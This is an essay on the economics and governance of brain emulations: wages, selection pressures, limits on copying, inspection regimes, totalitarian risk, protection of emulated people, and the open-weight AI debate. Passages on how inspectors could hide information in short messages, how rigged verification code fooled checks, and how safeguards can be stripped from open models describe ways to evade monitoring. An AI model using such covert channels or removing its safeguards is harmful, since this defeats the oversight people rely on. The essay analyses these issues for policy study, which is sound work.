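Economists and bloggers argued in 2025 over what AGI would do to human pay. Tabarrok (2025) took the optimistic side in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. The usual argument for that side is comparative advantage: even if AI is better at everything, both sides gain when people do the work at which their disadvantage is smallest. Barnett (2025) replied in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage guarantees people useful work but not wages high enough to buy food. In a follow-up,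 *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) noted that Barnett basically accepted the literal claim that labour would keep some value. They disagreed about how much value it would keep.

Barnett is pessimistic about wages because some inputs, such as land, can't be manufactured. Suppose output is *A* *L*^a *K*^b *W*^c, where *A* is technology, *L* is labor, *K* is machines, *W* is land, and the three exponents add up to 1. If AI multiplies both workers and machines by *n* while land and technology stay fixed, wages are multiplied by *n*^(−*c*). For a thousandfold increase, wages fall by 29 percent if *c* is 0.05 and by 75 percent if it is 0.2. Better technology could offset the fall for many years, but Barnett thinks it will eventually run into physical limits. He guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within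 100.

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell finds that wages reliably fall only if AI is a nearly perfect substitute for people and returns diminish as the whole economy grows. He thinks these returns diminish only weakly at present, because natural resources receive a small share of income. But wages could also fall if investors moved capital out of the tools that people use and into machines that work alone. Barnett commented that the two articles were consistent, and that he found the conditions for very low wages more plausible.

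Emulations would be in a worse position than biological people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows that in an economy with AGI and abundant compute, nobody can earn more than the cost of the compute that AI would need to do the same work. A biological worker can still be useful at that wage, because a brain that runs on food leaves the computers free for something else. An emulation occupies computers that could be running the AI. If *p* is the price of a unit of compute, an emulation can stay in work only if

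*p* × (compute AI needs for the job) ≥ *p* × (compute the emulation needs)

Suppose the emulation costs $2.00 an hour to run, and AI could do an hour of the lawyer's work with 50 cents' worth of compute. The emulation could charge no more than 50 cents, so it would lose $1.50 every hour. Free copying would then not lead to a surge in emulated lawyers, because even one willing to work for the lowest wage could not pay for its compute. Cheaper chips would not help, because they would reduce the cost of running the AI by the same proportion.

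Some jobs might survive. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work such as crafts and hospitality. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, but may leave some supplementary work to people. Restrepo thinks much of today's work may never be important enough to automate (Fortune 2026). This would help emulations less than people, because even an emulated hotel receptionist would have to outbid AI for hardware. Emulations could do so only where customers would pay extra for a human mind or a particular person.

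The rest would have to live on savings, charity or public support. At $2.00 an hour, running one emulation continuously costs $17,520 a year. With a 5 percent return, an emulation would need about $350,000 invested to keep running at human speed, or about $350 at a thousandth of that speed.

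## Could a central authority limit copying, and what would that risk?

Unrestricted copying could change what emulated people are like as well as what they earn. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, supposes that some emulations spend part of their income on music, friendship, sport and conversation, while others spend everything on work and more copies of themselves. In this scenario, the second group grows faster until it owns almost everything, and most of what people now enjoy for its own sake disappears.

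Bostrom also describes a stranger version in which emulations buy modules to do more and more of their thinking, first for accounts and letters, and eventually for their personal affairs. Each purchase makes the buyer more competitive. The resulting economy could be rich and technologically advanced but contain no one who is conscious. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but sees no good reason to be confident that competition will avoid them.

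In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi points to the rise of farming as a possible precedent. Farmers got more food from a given area than foragers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, and most people would probably have rejected the change if asked.

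### How fast would the slower lineages lose?

Take two lineages of equal size, and suppose that one spends enough on leisure to hold its growth rate to a fraction *g* of its rival's. When the rival has doubled *n* times, the slower lineage's size compared with the rival's is

relative size = 2^(−(1 − *g*)*n*)

The table uses *g* = 0.9, so the slower lineage gives up a tenth of its growth.

| Rival's doublings | Rival's total growth | Slower lineage's relative size | Time, at one doubling every 4 weeks |
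|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 1/2 | 9 months |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 1/4 | 18 months |
| 44 | 18 trillion-fold | 1/21 | 3.4 years |
| 100 | 10^30-fold | 1/1,000 | 7.7 years |

No rival could grow enough on Earth to produce the ruinous-looking result in the last row. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as people now use, so an economy that captured all of it would run out of new energy after about 44 doublings. Space settlement would not keep the doublings going for long either. Bostrom notes that even settlers spreading at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of the time. If the faster lineage grew a millionfold, the slower one would fall to a quarter of its rival's size but would still have grown about 260,000-fold.

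Leisure becomes more dangerous when growth stops, because lineages would then bid against one another for a fixed stock of computers. If free copying had already pushed pay down to the cost of upkeep, a worker who spent a tenth of that pay on music could not pay for hardware. People who owned their computers could carry on, as long as nobody took them away.

Bostrom doubts that property rights would hold that well. He also thinks that even a secure minority with a shrinking share of the world's wealth would be a disaster, because its rivals would use up resources that could have supported better lives. He is counting lives that never happen as a great loss, so someone who cares mainly about people who already exist could accept a secure minority much more easily.

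### Hanson's more relaxed view

Hanson accepted much of the mechanism in 1994 but was far less troubled by it. He expected selection to favour emulations whose choices earned their lineage the highest long-run financial return. Those too reluctant to copy themselves would be outcompeted, as would those who copied themselves just because they liked company. Leisure would survive if it made people more productive, and other "frills" would disappear.

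Hanson argued that this would return humanity to its usual condition. In his view, we like comfort, adventure and friendship because these tastes helped our ancestors to multiply, and small families in rich countries are a temporary mismatch between old tastes and new surroundings. He also denied that poverty would be bad from the point of view of someone who chose it. An emulation who makes many poor copies of herself prefers that to being one rich person, much as parents give up leisure to have children.

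The comparison with parents is convincing for a single decision to make a copy, but less so for the combined result of a thousand such decisions, because each person chooses only the next step. For example, foragers who planted a few seeds did not choose the poorer diet their descendants would have as farmers.

Bayesian Investor (2017) gives a better reason to worry less. Designers could probably make minds that enjoy work, and the instructions for valuing fun should take up very little of a mind. If keeping those instructions slowed a lineage's growth by 0.1 percent, it would be only 7 percent smaller than a rival without them after the rival had doubled 100 times. So a great deal depends on how much a good life would slow growth, and nobody can measure that yet.

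### Does exact copying keep values fixed?

Copying software exactly might not be enough to preserve a lineage's values forever. Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes, and a check before each copy starts, could almost eliminate accidental changes. But people would still change as they learned, grew older, added abilities or combined modules from different minds. To prevent that, a government might have to ban self-improvement and stop social institutions from changing. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself.

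Saved states offer a gentler way to limit changes in an emulation's values. Bostrom suggests a safety pact, in which an emulation about to alter herself first makes a copy and gives it the power to undo the alteration if it dislikes the person she has become. Regular resets would keep values more stable but would limit learning.

None of this stops selection among people who differed from the start. Suppose one of a thousand scanned people will give up all leisure, so everyone else's copies multiply at only 90 percent of the rate his do. His copies will match all the others combined after doubling about 100 times. If the others multiply at half his rate, his copies will match them after 20 doublings, which take about 80 weeks at one doubling every four weeks. Hanson pointed out that exact copying makes the takeover more reliable, because copies inherit values far more faithfully than children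 do.

Bostrom therefore thinks a society would have to change which ways of living are rewarded. It could ban the most competitive practices, but a tax would waste less. If the two lineages in the table were the same size, taking 5 percent of the faster one's growth and giving it to the slower one would make them grow equally fast. The tax would be small, but someone would have to collect it from every lineage in the world for as long as they competed.

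### Could anyone find the hidden copies?

Emulations would be hard to hide at first. If an emulation needs 20,000 GPUs, and each GPU draws about a kilowatt including cooling, it would use 20 megawatts, about as much as 16,000 American homes. The power company and the chip supplier would both know about a customer of that size.

They would not know what the customer was running. Those 20,000 GPUs would be only about 0.05 percent of the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026. From outside the building, an emulation could look much like an AI system in training. Inspectors could use a register of large computers to decide where to go, but they would still have to examine the software.

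Bayesian Investor thinks this would be very hard, because the authority would have to inspect almost any program and understand it well enough that the owner could not mislead inspectors about shortcuts. A limit on numbers would be easier to enforce than a rule about values, because an inspector who found an emulation could count it but might not notice that its owner had removed its interest in music.

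Physical controls would also weaken once an emulation could run on a single chip, because a hidden copy would use no more power than an electric heater. Bayesian Investor expects restrictions on scanners and server farms to delay an emulation economy only somewhat, since ordinary people will eventually be able to make the equipment at home.

Enforcement need not be perfect, though. Most governments tolerate some drunk driving and punish enough of it to keep it rare. Bayesian Investor suggests that an authority could likewise put up with violators until they reached 1 or 2 percent of the population, then suppress them. That depends on how long it would have to react. Suppose violators start at 1 percent and double every four weeks:

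- If everyone else grows 90 percent as fast, violators reach half the population in about five years.
- If everyone else grows half as fast, they get there in about a year.
- If everyone else is biological and hardly grows at all, they need about six months.

Waiting might therefore be safe if a violator only slightly alters existing emulations, but it would be reckless if a government is trying to ban emulation altogether.

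### Countries that gain by allowing it

Shulman warned that a government that enforced limits on copying at home could fall behind foreign rivals that did not. Bostrom points out that governments that expected this might drop their limits before losing any ground. Hanson thought in 1994 that a ban would only delay emulation unless there was a world government or a strong agreement among many states.

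The risk also depends on how much the limits slow a country's growth. If the country starts level with a rival that doubles in size every four weeks, and the limits reduce its growth rate by a tenth, the rival will be about 2.5 times as large after a year. If the limits halve its growth rate, the rival will be about 90 times as large after one year and about 8,000 times as large after two.

Countries have sometimes agreed to give up an advantage, as when they largely stopped using CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Bayesian Investor thinks such agreements succeed when people agree on the goal and how to measure it, and when catching cheats takes few resources compared with what cheats gain. Assadi gives a small example from the Turkish town of Alanya, where fishers limited licences, drew lots for numbered spots, moved along one spot each day and did the monitoring themselves.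 Lineages could not watch one another's data centres so easily, and a lineage with a secret workforce would gain much more than a fisher with a good spot.

Existing international bodies are also weak. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it has no force of its own.

For these reasons Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could steer the evolution of emulations. A singleton could be a world government, an alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that included a way of enforcing itself. It could leave most of its inhabitants' lives alone.

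Assadi adds that strong defence offers an escape that requires no agreement. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery make it very hard to coerce. A country that limited copying could fall behind economically and still keep its own laws if attacking it would do the attacker too much harm. Bostrom's "only" is therefore too strong for mild limits, since a country might well hold out against an economy 2.5 times its size, though it would have much less hope against one 8,000 times larger.

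If world government, firm agreement and strong defence are the only ways to avoid a future that nobody chose, the chance of that future is at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who thinks each has a 70 percent chance of failing if the others fail would have to put the risk at 34 percent or more. Assadi uses the calculation to show how confident a person must be that at least one of the three will work in order to dismiss the danger, and does not estimate the risk.

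### Inspectors copied from both sides

Shulman proposed a way for rival powers to enforce a treaty without trusting each other. It could apply, for example, to two states, each governed by copies from its own loyal lineage.

1. Each state supplies copies to joint inspection teams, so every team includes people whom each government trusts.
2. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering. Both governments can read the code, and both check the feeds that supply the team's sight and hearing.
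3. The team goes into each country and looks for violations. Every member has a separate way to raise the alarm.
4. Members can send only short, public messages, to keep them from passing secrets in code.
5. At regular intervals, the operators restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state, and the inspectors forget what they have seen.

Governments often refuse inspections because even an honest inspector learns where the weapons are. Assadi notes that the United States might struggle to prove its nuclear forces could survive an attack without helping an enemy destroy them. An inspector who will forget everything except whether the treaty was broken is much safer to admit. Shulman thought that states could add more lineages to the scheme until it became a global singleton.

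The shared program is an obvious target. Assadi describes a 2015 contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in which programmers wrote warhead-checking code that looked sound but was secretly designed to give false results. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. A stricter programming language might have prevented this, but two governments could still misunderstand what their shared program would do.

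Short messages could leak more than they seem to. If a daily report could be worded in 16 harmless ways, seven reports could single out one of 268 million places, enough to locate a missile silo anywhere on land to within about a square kilometre. An inspector and a copy back home could both remember a code from before the save, so they would not need to discuss one after the inspector left. Fixed yes-or-no forms would leak far less, but would make complicated violations harder to report.

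The location of the team's hardware also creates problems. If the team runs on computers inside the country it is inspecting, that country physically holds minds from its rival's ruling lineage. If it managed to steal one, it would have a template to question and experiment on. If the team stays on computers at home and works through remote sensors, the host can tamper with the sensors. Either way, the team can't search a data centre it doesn't know about.

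Even inspection teams that worked perfectly would protect only the powers that supplied the inspectors. They would help two governments catch each other cheating, but would not protect citizens if both governments agreed to oppress them. They would also come too late to limit the rush to copy the first templates, because Shulman's scheme needs states that already have many well-tested emulations.

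### Is the danger great enough to justify global policing?

Bostrom later made a broader case for strong policing. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The few people who want to destroy a city would then be able to do it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nothing reliably settles the most serious conflicts between states, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

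Bostrom's general remedy combines much stronger preventive policing with much stronger global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, he describes a society where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He also warns against waiting for a clear threat to start building such a system, since that would take years and the threat might become clear only days ahead.

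Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and emulation fits it only partly. A small group with thousands of copied weapons engineers might cause devastation on the scale it describes, as might a state whose soldiers and leaders did not mind heavy losses. Low pay and vanishing leisure, however bad, would not count as devastation if output kept rising and nobody died. Bostrom also wants policing that can stop acts which more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose, and copying yourself to earn a living is unlikely to be one of them. His argument therefore supports watching emulations that could build weapons far more than a general limit on copying.

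Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should look just as hard for unfamiliar harms. He also said he had seen no data showing that individuals and small groups were becoming more destructive over time. The lack of data is a fair answer to people who say this trend has already begun, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who worries about an invention that nobody has made yet.

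### Rulers who need no successor

A world authority strong enough to limit copying might itself be catastrophic. Bostrom acknowledges this in both papers. In the later one, he calls world government a possible "single point of failure" because, if a vicious ideology captured it, no other country would remain to show a better way to live.

In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan observes that the worst totalitarian regimes did not last very long, and asks whether that was luck. Soviet killing fell after Stalin died, and China began to open its economy after Mao died. To last, a regime must therefore find successors who still believe in it. But if it has freer neighbours, it must either let its future leaders learn from them, which weakens their belief, or fall dangerously behind. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem,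 and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

Emulation could remove a dictator's need for a successor. With backups, he could survive old age and assassination, and if he feared becoming less ruthless, he could have himself restored from an earlier copy. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* describes a similar possibility with AI, in which a dictator leaves a system in charge that keeps pursuing his goals after he dies.

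Even a ruler who never died would not be enough to make a regime permanent. 80,000 Hours names three things that have brought such regimes down: foreign competition, resistance at home and failed succession. If each had, for illustration, a 2 percent chance of ending a regime in any year, half of all regimes would fall within about 11 years. Without the succession problem, half would fall within 17 years, and without foreign competition either, within 34. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a total risk below 0.07 percent a year.

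Emulation could also help a ruler suppress resistance at home, by supplying police and soldiers copied from loyal people. Foreign competition would remain as a check on the ruler, but a world authority would remove it. The most dangerous combination is therefore a copied ruler, copied guards and no independent countries, and an authority created to limit copying everywhere could itself end countries' independence.

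Emulated rulers would have weaknesses of their own. Whoever ran the ruler's computer could pause him, or edit him and conceal the change. Every backup would need guards, because anyone with access to one could start a rival with the same memories and an equal claim to rule. A ruler restored from a ten-year-old backup would know nothing that had happened since, including which of his ministers had plotted against him.

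Estimates of the risk are little more than guesses. In Bet On It, Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent. Even a chance that small could matter a great deal, because stable totalitarianism, by definition, could not be undone.

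That makes a world authority a poor first response to slow changes in values. If living well slows a lineage's growth by only a tenth, the shift would take years and people could watch it happen. But while they waited, the lineages that gained from free copying would grow richer every month, and by the time most people wanted a limit, those lineages might be able to block it.

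## Would one protector or many serve emulated people better?

Limits on copying would do little for an emulation whose own host mistreats her. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) pointed out that anyone with access to the computer can erase, change or secretly copy an emulated person. Her survival also depends on hardware that she may not control. Sandberg suggested strict privacy rules and legal protection or ownership of the hardware, since it is in a sense the emulation's body.

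In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) doubts that a single authority would enforce emulated people's rights well, and proposes that protectors compete for emulations as customers.

### Degrees of vulnerability

Chomanski borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person, B, is vulnerable to another, A, if and only if:

- B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish;
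- B can get it only from A; and
- A is free to withhold it.

An emulation needs compute to keep running. If a single company runs her and no law requires it to continue, she meets all three conditions.

Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. Someone who depends on a supplier is less vulnerable if what they get is helpful but not vital, if several independent suppliers offer it, or if rules limit the supplier's discretion. An emulation will always need compute, so unless she owns her hardware, her safety depends on how many suppliers there are and what rules bind them. Advocates of diffusion can promise more suppliers, while advocates of central control can promise stricter rules.

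A newly created emulation depends on other people for her survival without having chosen to, and her dependence may last as long as she does. Adults often depend on others for their survival too, but airline passengers, for example, choose their flight, and it ends in a few hours. Chomanski compares the emulation to a very small child with an adult's mind.

### The genie's offer

Chomanski uses a thought experiment to ask whether it would be wrong to create someone so dependent. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise probably never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. But the genie will also implant an indestructible device that can change the child's moods, intelligence and personality, or kill the child instantly. Balthasar, the man considering the offer, would control the device for the child's whole life.

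Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, because nobody will misuse the device. He must refuse if people there are selfish and enjoy cruelty, and appointing inspectors would not help because they would be cruel too. Real people are mostly self-interested, though a few are saints or sadists. Chomanski concludes that whether someone may create an emulation depends largely on how those with power over her are likely to behave.

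Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit would object to the first case because they think a person who lives at another's mercy is unfree, even if the other is kind. Someone who agrees will want to limit the host's power over an emulation, however well the host behaves.

### Self-interested officials

Chomanski rejects both unregulated emulation and a ban. A ban would give up the benefits of emulation and might leave the technology to black markets. A government could instead license creators, monitor them and punish abuse, but its officials would be as self-interested as the scientists they regulated and might know too little to help.

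If a licence brings money or prestige, applicants have a reason to seek influence over whoever grants it. On monitoring, Chomanski cites child-protection studies in which mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Emulations might fare worse, since most parents love their children and laboratory staff may feel nothing for their software. Review boards, which approve research on people and animals, are no more reassuring, because researchers have no workable way to measure how well the boards protect anyone.

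This evidence is weaker than it looks. Officials tend to investigate families already in trouble, so a study that finds no improvement afterwards does not show that children would be just as safe without an agency. It is also unknown whether review boards work, which does not mean that they fail. Chomanski offers no data on private protection agencies, which would have to hire from the same imperfect population.

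### Protectors for hire

Chomanski assumes that emulations could earn money and would spend some of it on protection. Security firms would then compete for their business, and a firm that neglected a client would lose her to a rival. Any mistreated emulation would be a potential customer, so firms would have a reason to look for abuse. They might monitor energy use to find secret laboratories.

In another version, emulations could choose their citizenship, and countries would compete for their taxes by offering them good conditions. Chomanski presents both ideas only as sketches.

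If an emulation would be the same person as the original, the original could hire a protector before the scan and would have a strong motive to do so. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on long-term preservation of the body, mentions the fear of being run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have one's interests at heart. People who believe the emulation would be them may feel this fear more strongly.

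All these arrangements protect an emulation by letting her leave. She must therefore be able to get out, pay for somewhere else to go, and know that no copy of her has stayed behind.

### Getting out

A host who controls an emulation's surroundings can block her messages or restore her to a state from before she wanted to leave. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company called OpenMind that builds an emulation, Emma, in 2080 from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma asks to leave the research centre, but security measures stop her each time she tries. The company also puts her in simulations where she believes she has escaped, and erases her memory if she then behaves badly.

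If a protection agency managed to contact Emma, she could not tell whether its offer was genuine or another test. Paying her would not solve this. Bradley and Saad argue that wages would hardly be fair when she could not look for other work or readily use the money. A protection agency also could not easily collect a fee from her.

An emulated person might not be able to escape a host even by dying, because the host can restart a saved copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore suggests considering a right to leave some conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded.

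### Paying for protection

Free copying could leave emulations with little to spend. The emulated lawyer who earns $2.51 an hour has 50 cents of it left after paying for hardware and training. In a working year of 2,000 hours, she could spend at most $1,000 on protection.

Copies of the same emulation could pool their money for protection. If 14 million copies each paid one cent for every hour worked, their lineage would raise $280 million a year, enough to hire a serious security firm. An emulation with few copies could not do this, and a stolen one would have no wages.

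Encryption might replace some of the guards protecting emulated people. The online essay *Secure homes for digital people* proposes combining an emulation and a private virtual home into one encrypted program that outsiders can run but cannot read or alter. The most direct method would slow the emulation down by a factor of about ten billion. According to the essay, cleverer methods might reduce the slowdown to a factor of 2, but 10 or 10,000 is also plausible.

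Even if protection only doubled the cost of the lawyer's hardware, from $2.00 to $4.00 an hour, it would cost more than she earns. Wages could rise to cover this if every emulation needed the same protection, but those willing to go without it would undercut the rest. A universal safety standard, enforced by law, would work better than leaving each worker to buy her own protection.

On an ordinary computer, encryption also can't stop an attacker from restarting her from a saved state and trying different messages until one persuades her to reveal her own code. The essay's remedy is a tamper-resistant chip that counts her steps and signs only one input for each step. She would refuse any unsigned input, but she would have to trust the chip's maker.

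She could divide that trust among several makers. Suppose five rival firms each run a counter, and she requires four signatures for every step. To run her with two different inputs at the same step, an attacker would need eight signatures. Honest counters sign only once per step, so at least three of the five would have to be corrupt. But any two firms could freeze her by refusing to sign.

### Proving that nothing stayed behind

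An emulation who moves to a new host cannot be sure that the old host deleted its copy of her. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) illustrates the problem by comparing a digital file to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key gives up its contents, but someone who returns a file may have kept an equally good copy.

Quantum states generally can't be copied, so cryptographers have designed ways to store encrypted data in them and get proof that it was deleted. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) extends this to customers who have only ordinary computers. The customer could check whether the server had leaked the data to a third party, and could later retrieve the data while making sure that the server lost it.

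Such a scheme might one day protect a stored template, but it could not protect copies already made in ordinary form. Keeping the same guarantee while the emulation was awake would probably require a quantum computer large enough to run her whole mind.

### One seller or a thousand owners?

Emulations would take far more compute to develop than to run, so Bradley and Saad think developers could mass-produce them soon after finishing the first and profit by selling their labour cheaply. In the story, OpenMind prepares special editions of Emma for armies and totalitarian regimes. A welfare officer at OpenMind might speak up for her within the company, but could not ensure that she had any say in the countries where buyers ran her.

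Bradley and Saad say that if developers release emulations as open source, mass proliferation "would proceed in a different manner". They do not say whether that would be better or worse for the emulations, and the answer probably depends on what the developers release. Wide access to software and computers gives an emulation more hosts to choose from, but wide access to an emulation's template could simply create more captives, because each holder runs a separate copy that depends on that holder alone.

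If ten of those thousand holders are cruel and inspectors catch nine, the tenth can still run as many copies as its computing power allows. A court can find and restrain a single seller more easily, but if that seller is cruel, every copy suffers. OpenMind, for example, mistreats Emma for millions of subjective years before it sells her to anyone.

Competition could lead developers to treat emulations more harshly. A company might argue that if it slowed down to treat its emulations well, a less ethical rival would win the market. Bradley and Saad answer that this excuse is self-fulfilling, because companies that act on it create the race they fear. They are right about companies as a group, but one careful company could still lose unless its rivals accepted the same rules.

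### Would the protectors stay separate?

An emulation and her host might hire different protection agencies, which would then need a way to settle disputes. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that such agencies would tend to turn into something like a state. According to a summary by Essential Scholars (2023), agencies that usually agreed would merge to save money. If agencies fought, either one would come to dominate or they would merge to avoid further conflict. Customers would also prefer a large agency because it could settle quarrels among its own clients more cheaply.

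The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* raises the objection that protection agencies could share rules and appeal courts while still competing, so one need not come to dominate. But if one did, it would have no rivals to keep its prices down or its quality up, and Nozick describes no political checks to replace that competition. Emulations who had hired competing protectors could end up under a single one that they couldn't vote out.

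Countries are less likely to merge, but they may compete to attract researchers and employers rather than the emulations themselves. Chomanski admits, when discussing animal emulations, that jurisdictions might narrow their definition of abuse to attract research, and offers no solution. Human emulations would face the same danger. An employer with millions of copies could threaten to move them all abroad, while a copy on subsistence pay would have little income for any country to tax.

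### A public protector that people can challenge

Republicans would give the job of protecting emulations to a public authority and let citizens contest its decisions. Chomanski considers this plausible but doubts that voters would study the rules for emulations, since most know little about policy in general. That is a good objection if only biological people can contest decisions, but emulations would know much more about their own treatment, and they could have the right to sue without each copy having a vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for giving digital people rights to property, contract and legal claims, but warns that some rights might make it easier for them to take power.

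Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to govern any hardware that could hold digital minds, including private computers. They suggest something like a child protection service, and note that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. Officials with the power to search could help a stolen copy with no money and no way to call for help. Officials could also protect people who did not ask for help. Bostrom and Shulman point out that one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members all consented. Such people would probably not hire a guard or move to a kinder country.

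The same powers would make a corrupt protector very dangerous. An inspector with full access to a data centre could copy or alter every emulated person in it, which is the threat Sandberg described.

Being able to choose a protector would help emulated animals even less. Chomanski concedes that competing agencies would probably not work for an emulated cat or dog, which could not sign a contract or apply for citizenship. Existing law is not an encouraging model either, since the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the animals researchers use most. Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on an animal emulation's behalf and keep part of the damages. The outsiders would then profit from abuse, though the creators' insurers might help prevent it. The proposal would also require a court that could force a laboratory to give access to its computers.

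Some human emulations would need the same help. Emma spends the equivalent of about a million years in states like dreaming or psychosis before she can think coherently, and until then she, like a mouse, could not hire a protector. Developers will probably emulate mice before people, and their first human emulations may be badly impaired, so the first emulations to need protection will probably be unable to buy it.

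## What does the dispute over open-weight AI models show?

AI companies already face a choice much like the one the owner of a human template would face. A trained AI model is mainly a file of numbers, called weights, that costs a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. A company can keep the file on its own computers and sell access to the model. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the company can't recall the copies.

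### Why publish the weights?

Supporters of open weights mostly want to avoid depending on a few suppliers. In a letter hosted by Microsoft (2026), technology firms and other organisations argue that open weights widen opportunity and strengthen competition. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

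Prices partly support the argument. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two models got equally far, but a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, and about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

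Unlike a customer of a closed model, a customer who has downloaded a model also can't lose access to it, even by government order. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on closed Anthropic models, requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls that reach unprecedented and reports that a customer with employees in Canada went to court. The White House later lifted the restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

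Another benefit of open weights is outside scrutiny. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers need the weights for several kinds of safety work, and that they can't repeat an experiment once a company retires the model they used. Open weights also let other people decide what a model may do, which the developer of a closed model decides alone. But the weights don't reveal the training data, which researchers need to trace a bias to its source.

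### Why keep them closed?

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far. Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because someone finds the flaw and issues a fix. They expected very capable AI to be different, because attackers can remove a model's safeguards or train it further to give it dangerous skills. Flaws in a model also take a long time to study and are hard to repair. Nobody can make users install the repaired version, and people who want to exploit a flaw have a reason to keep the old one.

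They concluded that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Their main worries were help with biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

### The marginal risk framework

A few months later Kapoor and colleagues argued that most warnings of this kind left out a comparison. A model that explains how a pathogen spreads adds little danger if an encyclopedia already explains it. They proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. An assessor would work through six steps:

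1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two threats. They rated the marginal risk as low for attacks that search for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same tools, and they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. They rated it as considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Such images existed before open models, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had made over 100,000 of them. But open image models could be tuned to depict a particular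 person and run on a phone or laptop, and people had already used them to do real harm.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete, including the cybersecurity analysis by Seger and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study could still be right.

The two groups disagreed more about what to do when evidence is lacking than about the facts. In 2024 there was little evidence that open language models had caused serious harm. The US government took that as a reason to hold off on restrictions, and a White House report that July found no need for them "right now", in the words of Fortune (2024). Seger and colleagues were worried about models that did not exist yet. If a release can't be undone, a government that waits for proof of harm will be too late to act.

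Kapoor and colleagues' low rating for software flaws now looks doubtful. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on better models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 researchers used GLM-5.3, an open model, to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Kapoor and colleagues had said that the risk would change as models improved, so the result counts against their rating but not their method.

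### Openness and racing

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers how openness would affect a race to build superintelligent AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be close together. Suppose a safe version needs six months of extra work, or runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead can still choose the safe version, but one with close rivals can't do so without letting someone less careful get ahead.

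More rivals also make it more likely that at least one will skip the safety work. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of skipping it, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent with three rivals and 88 percent with twenty.

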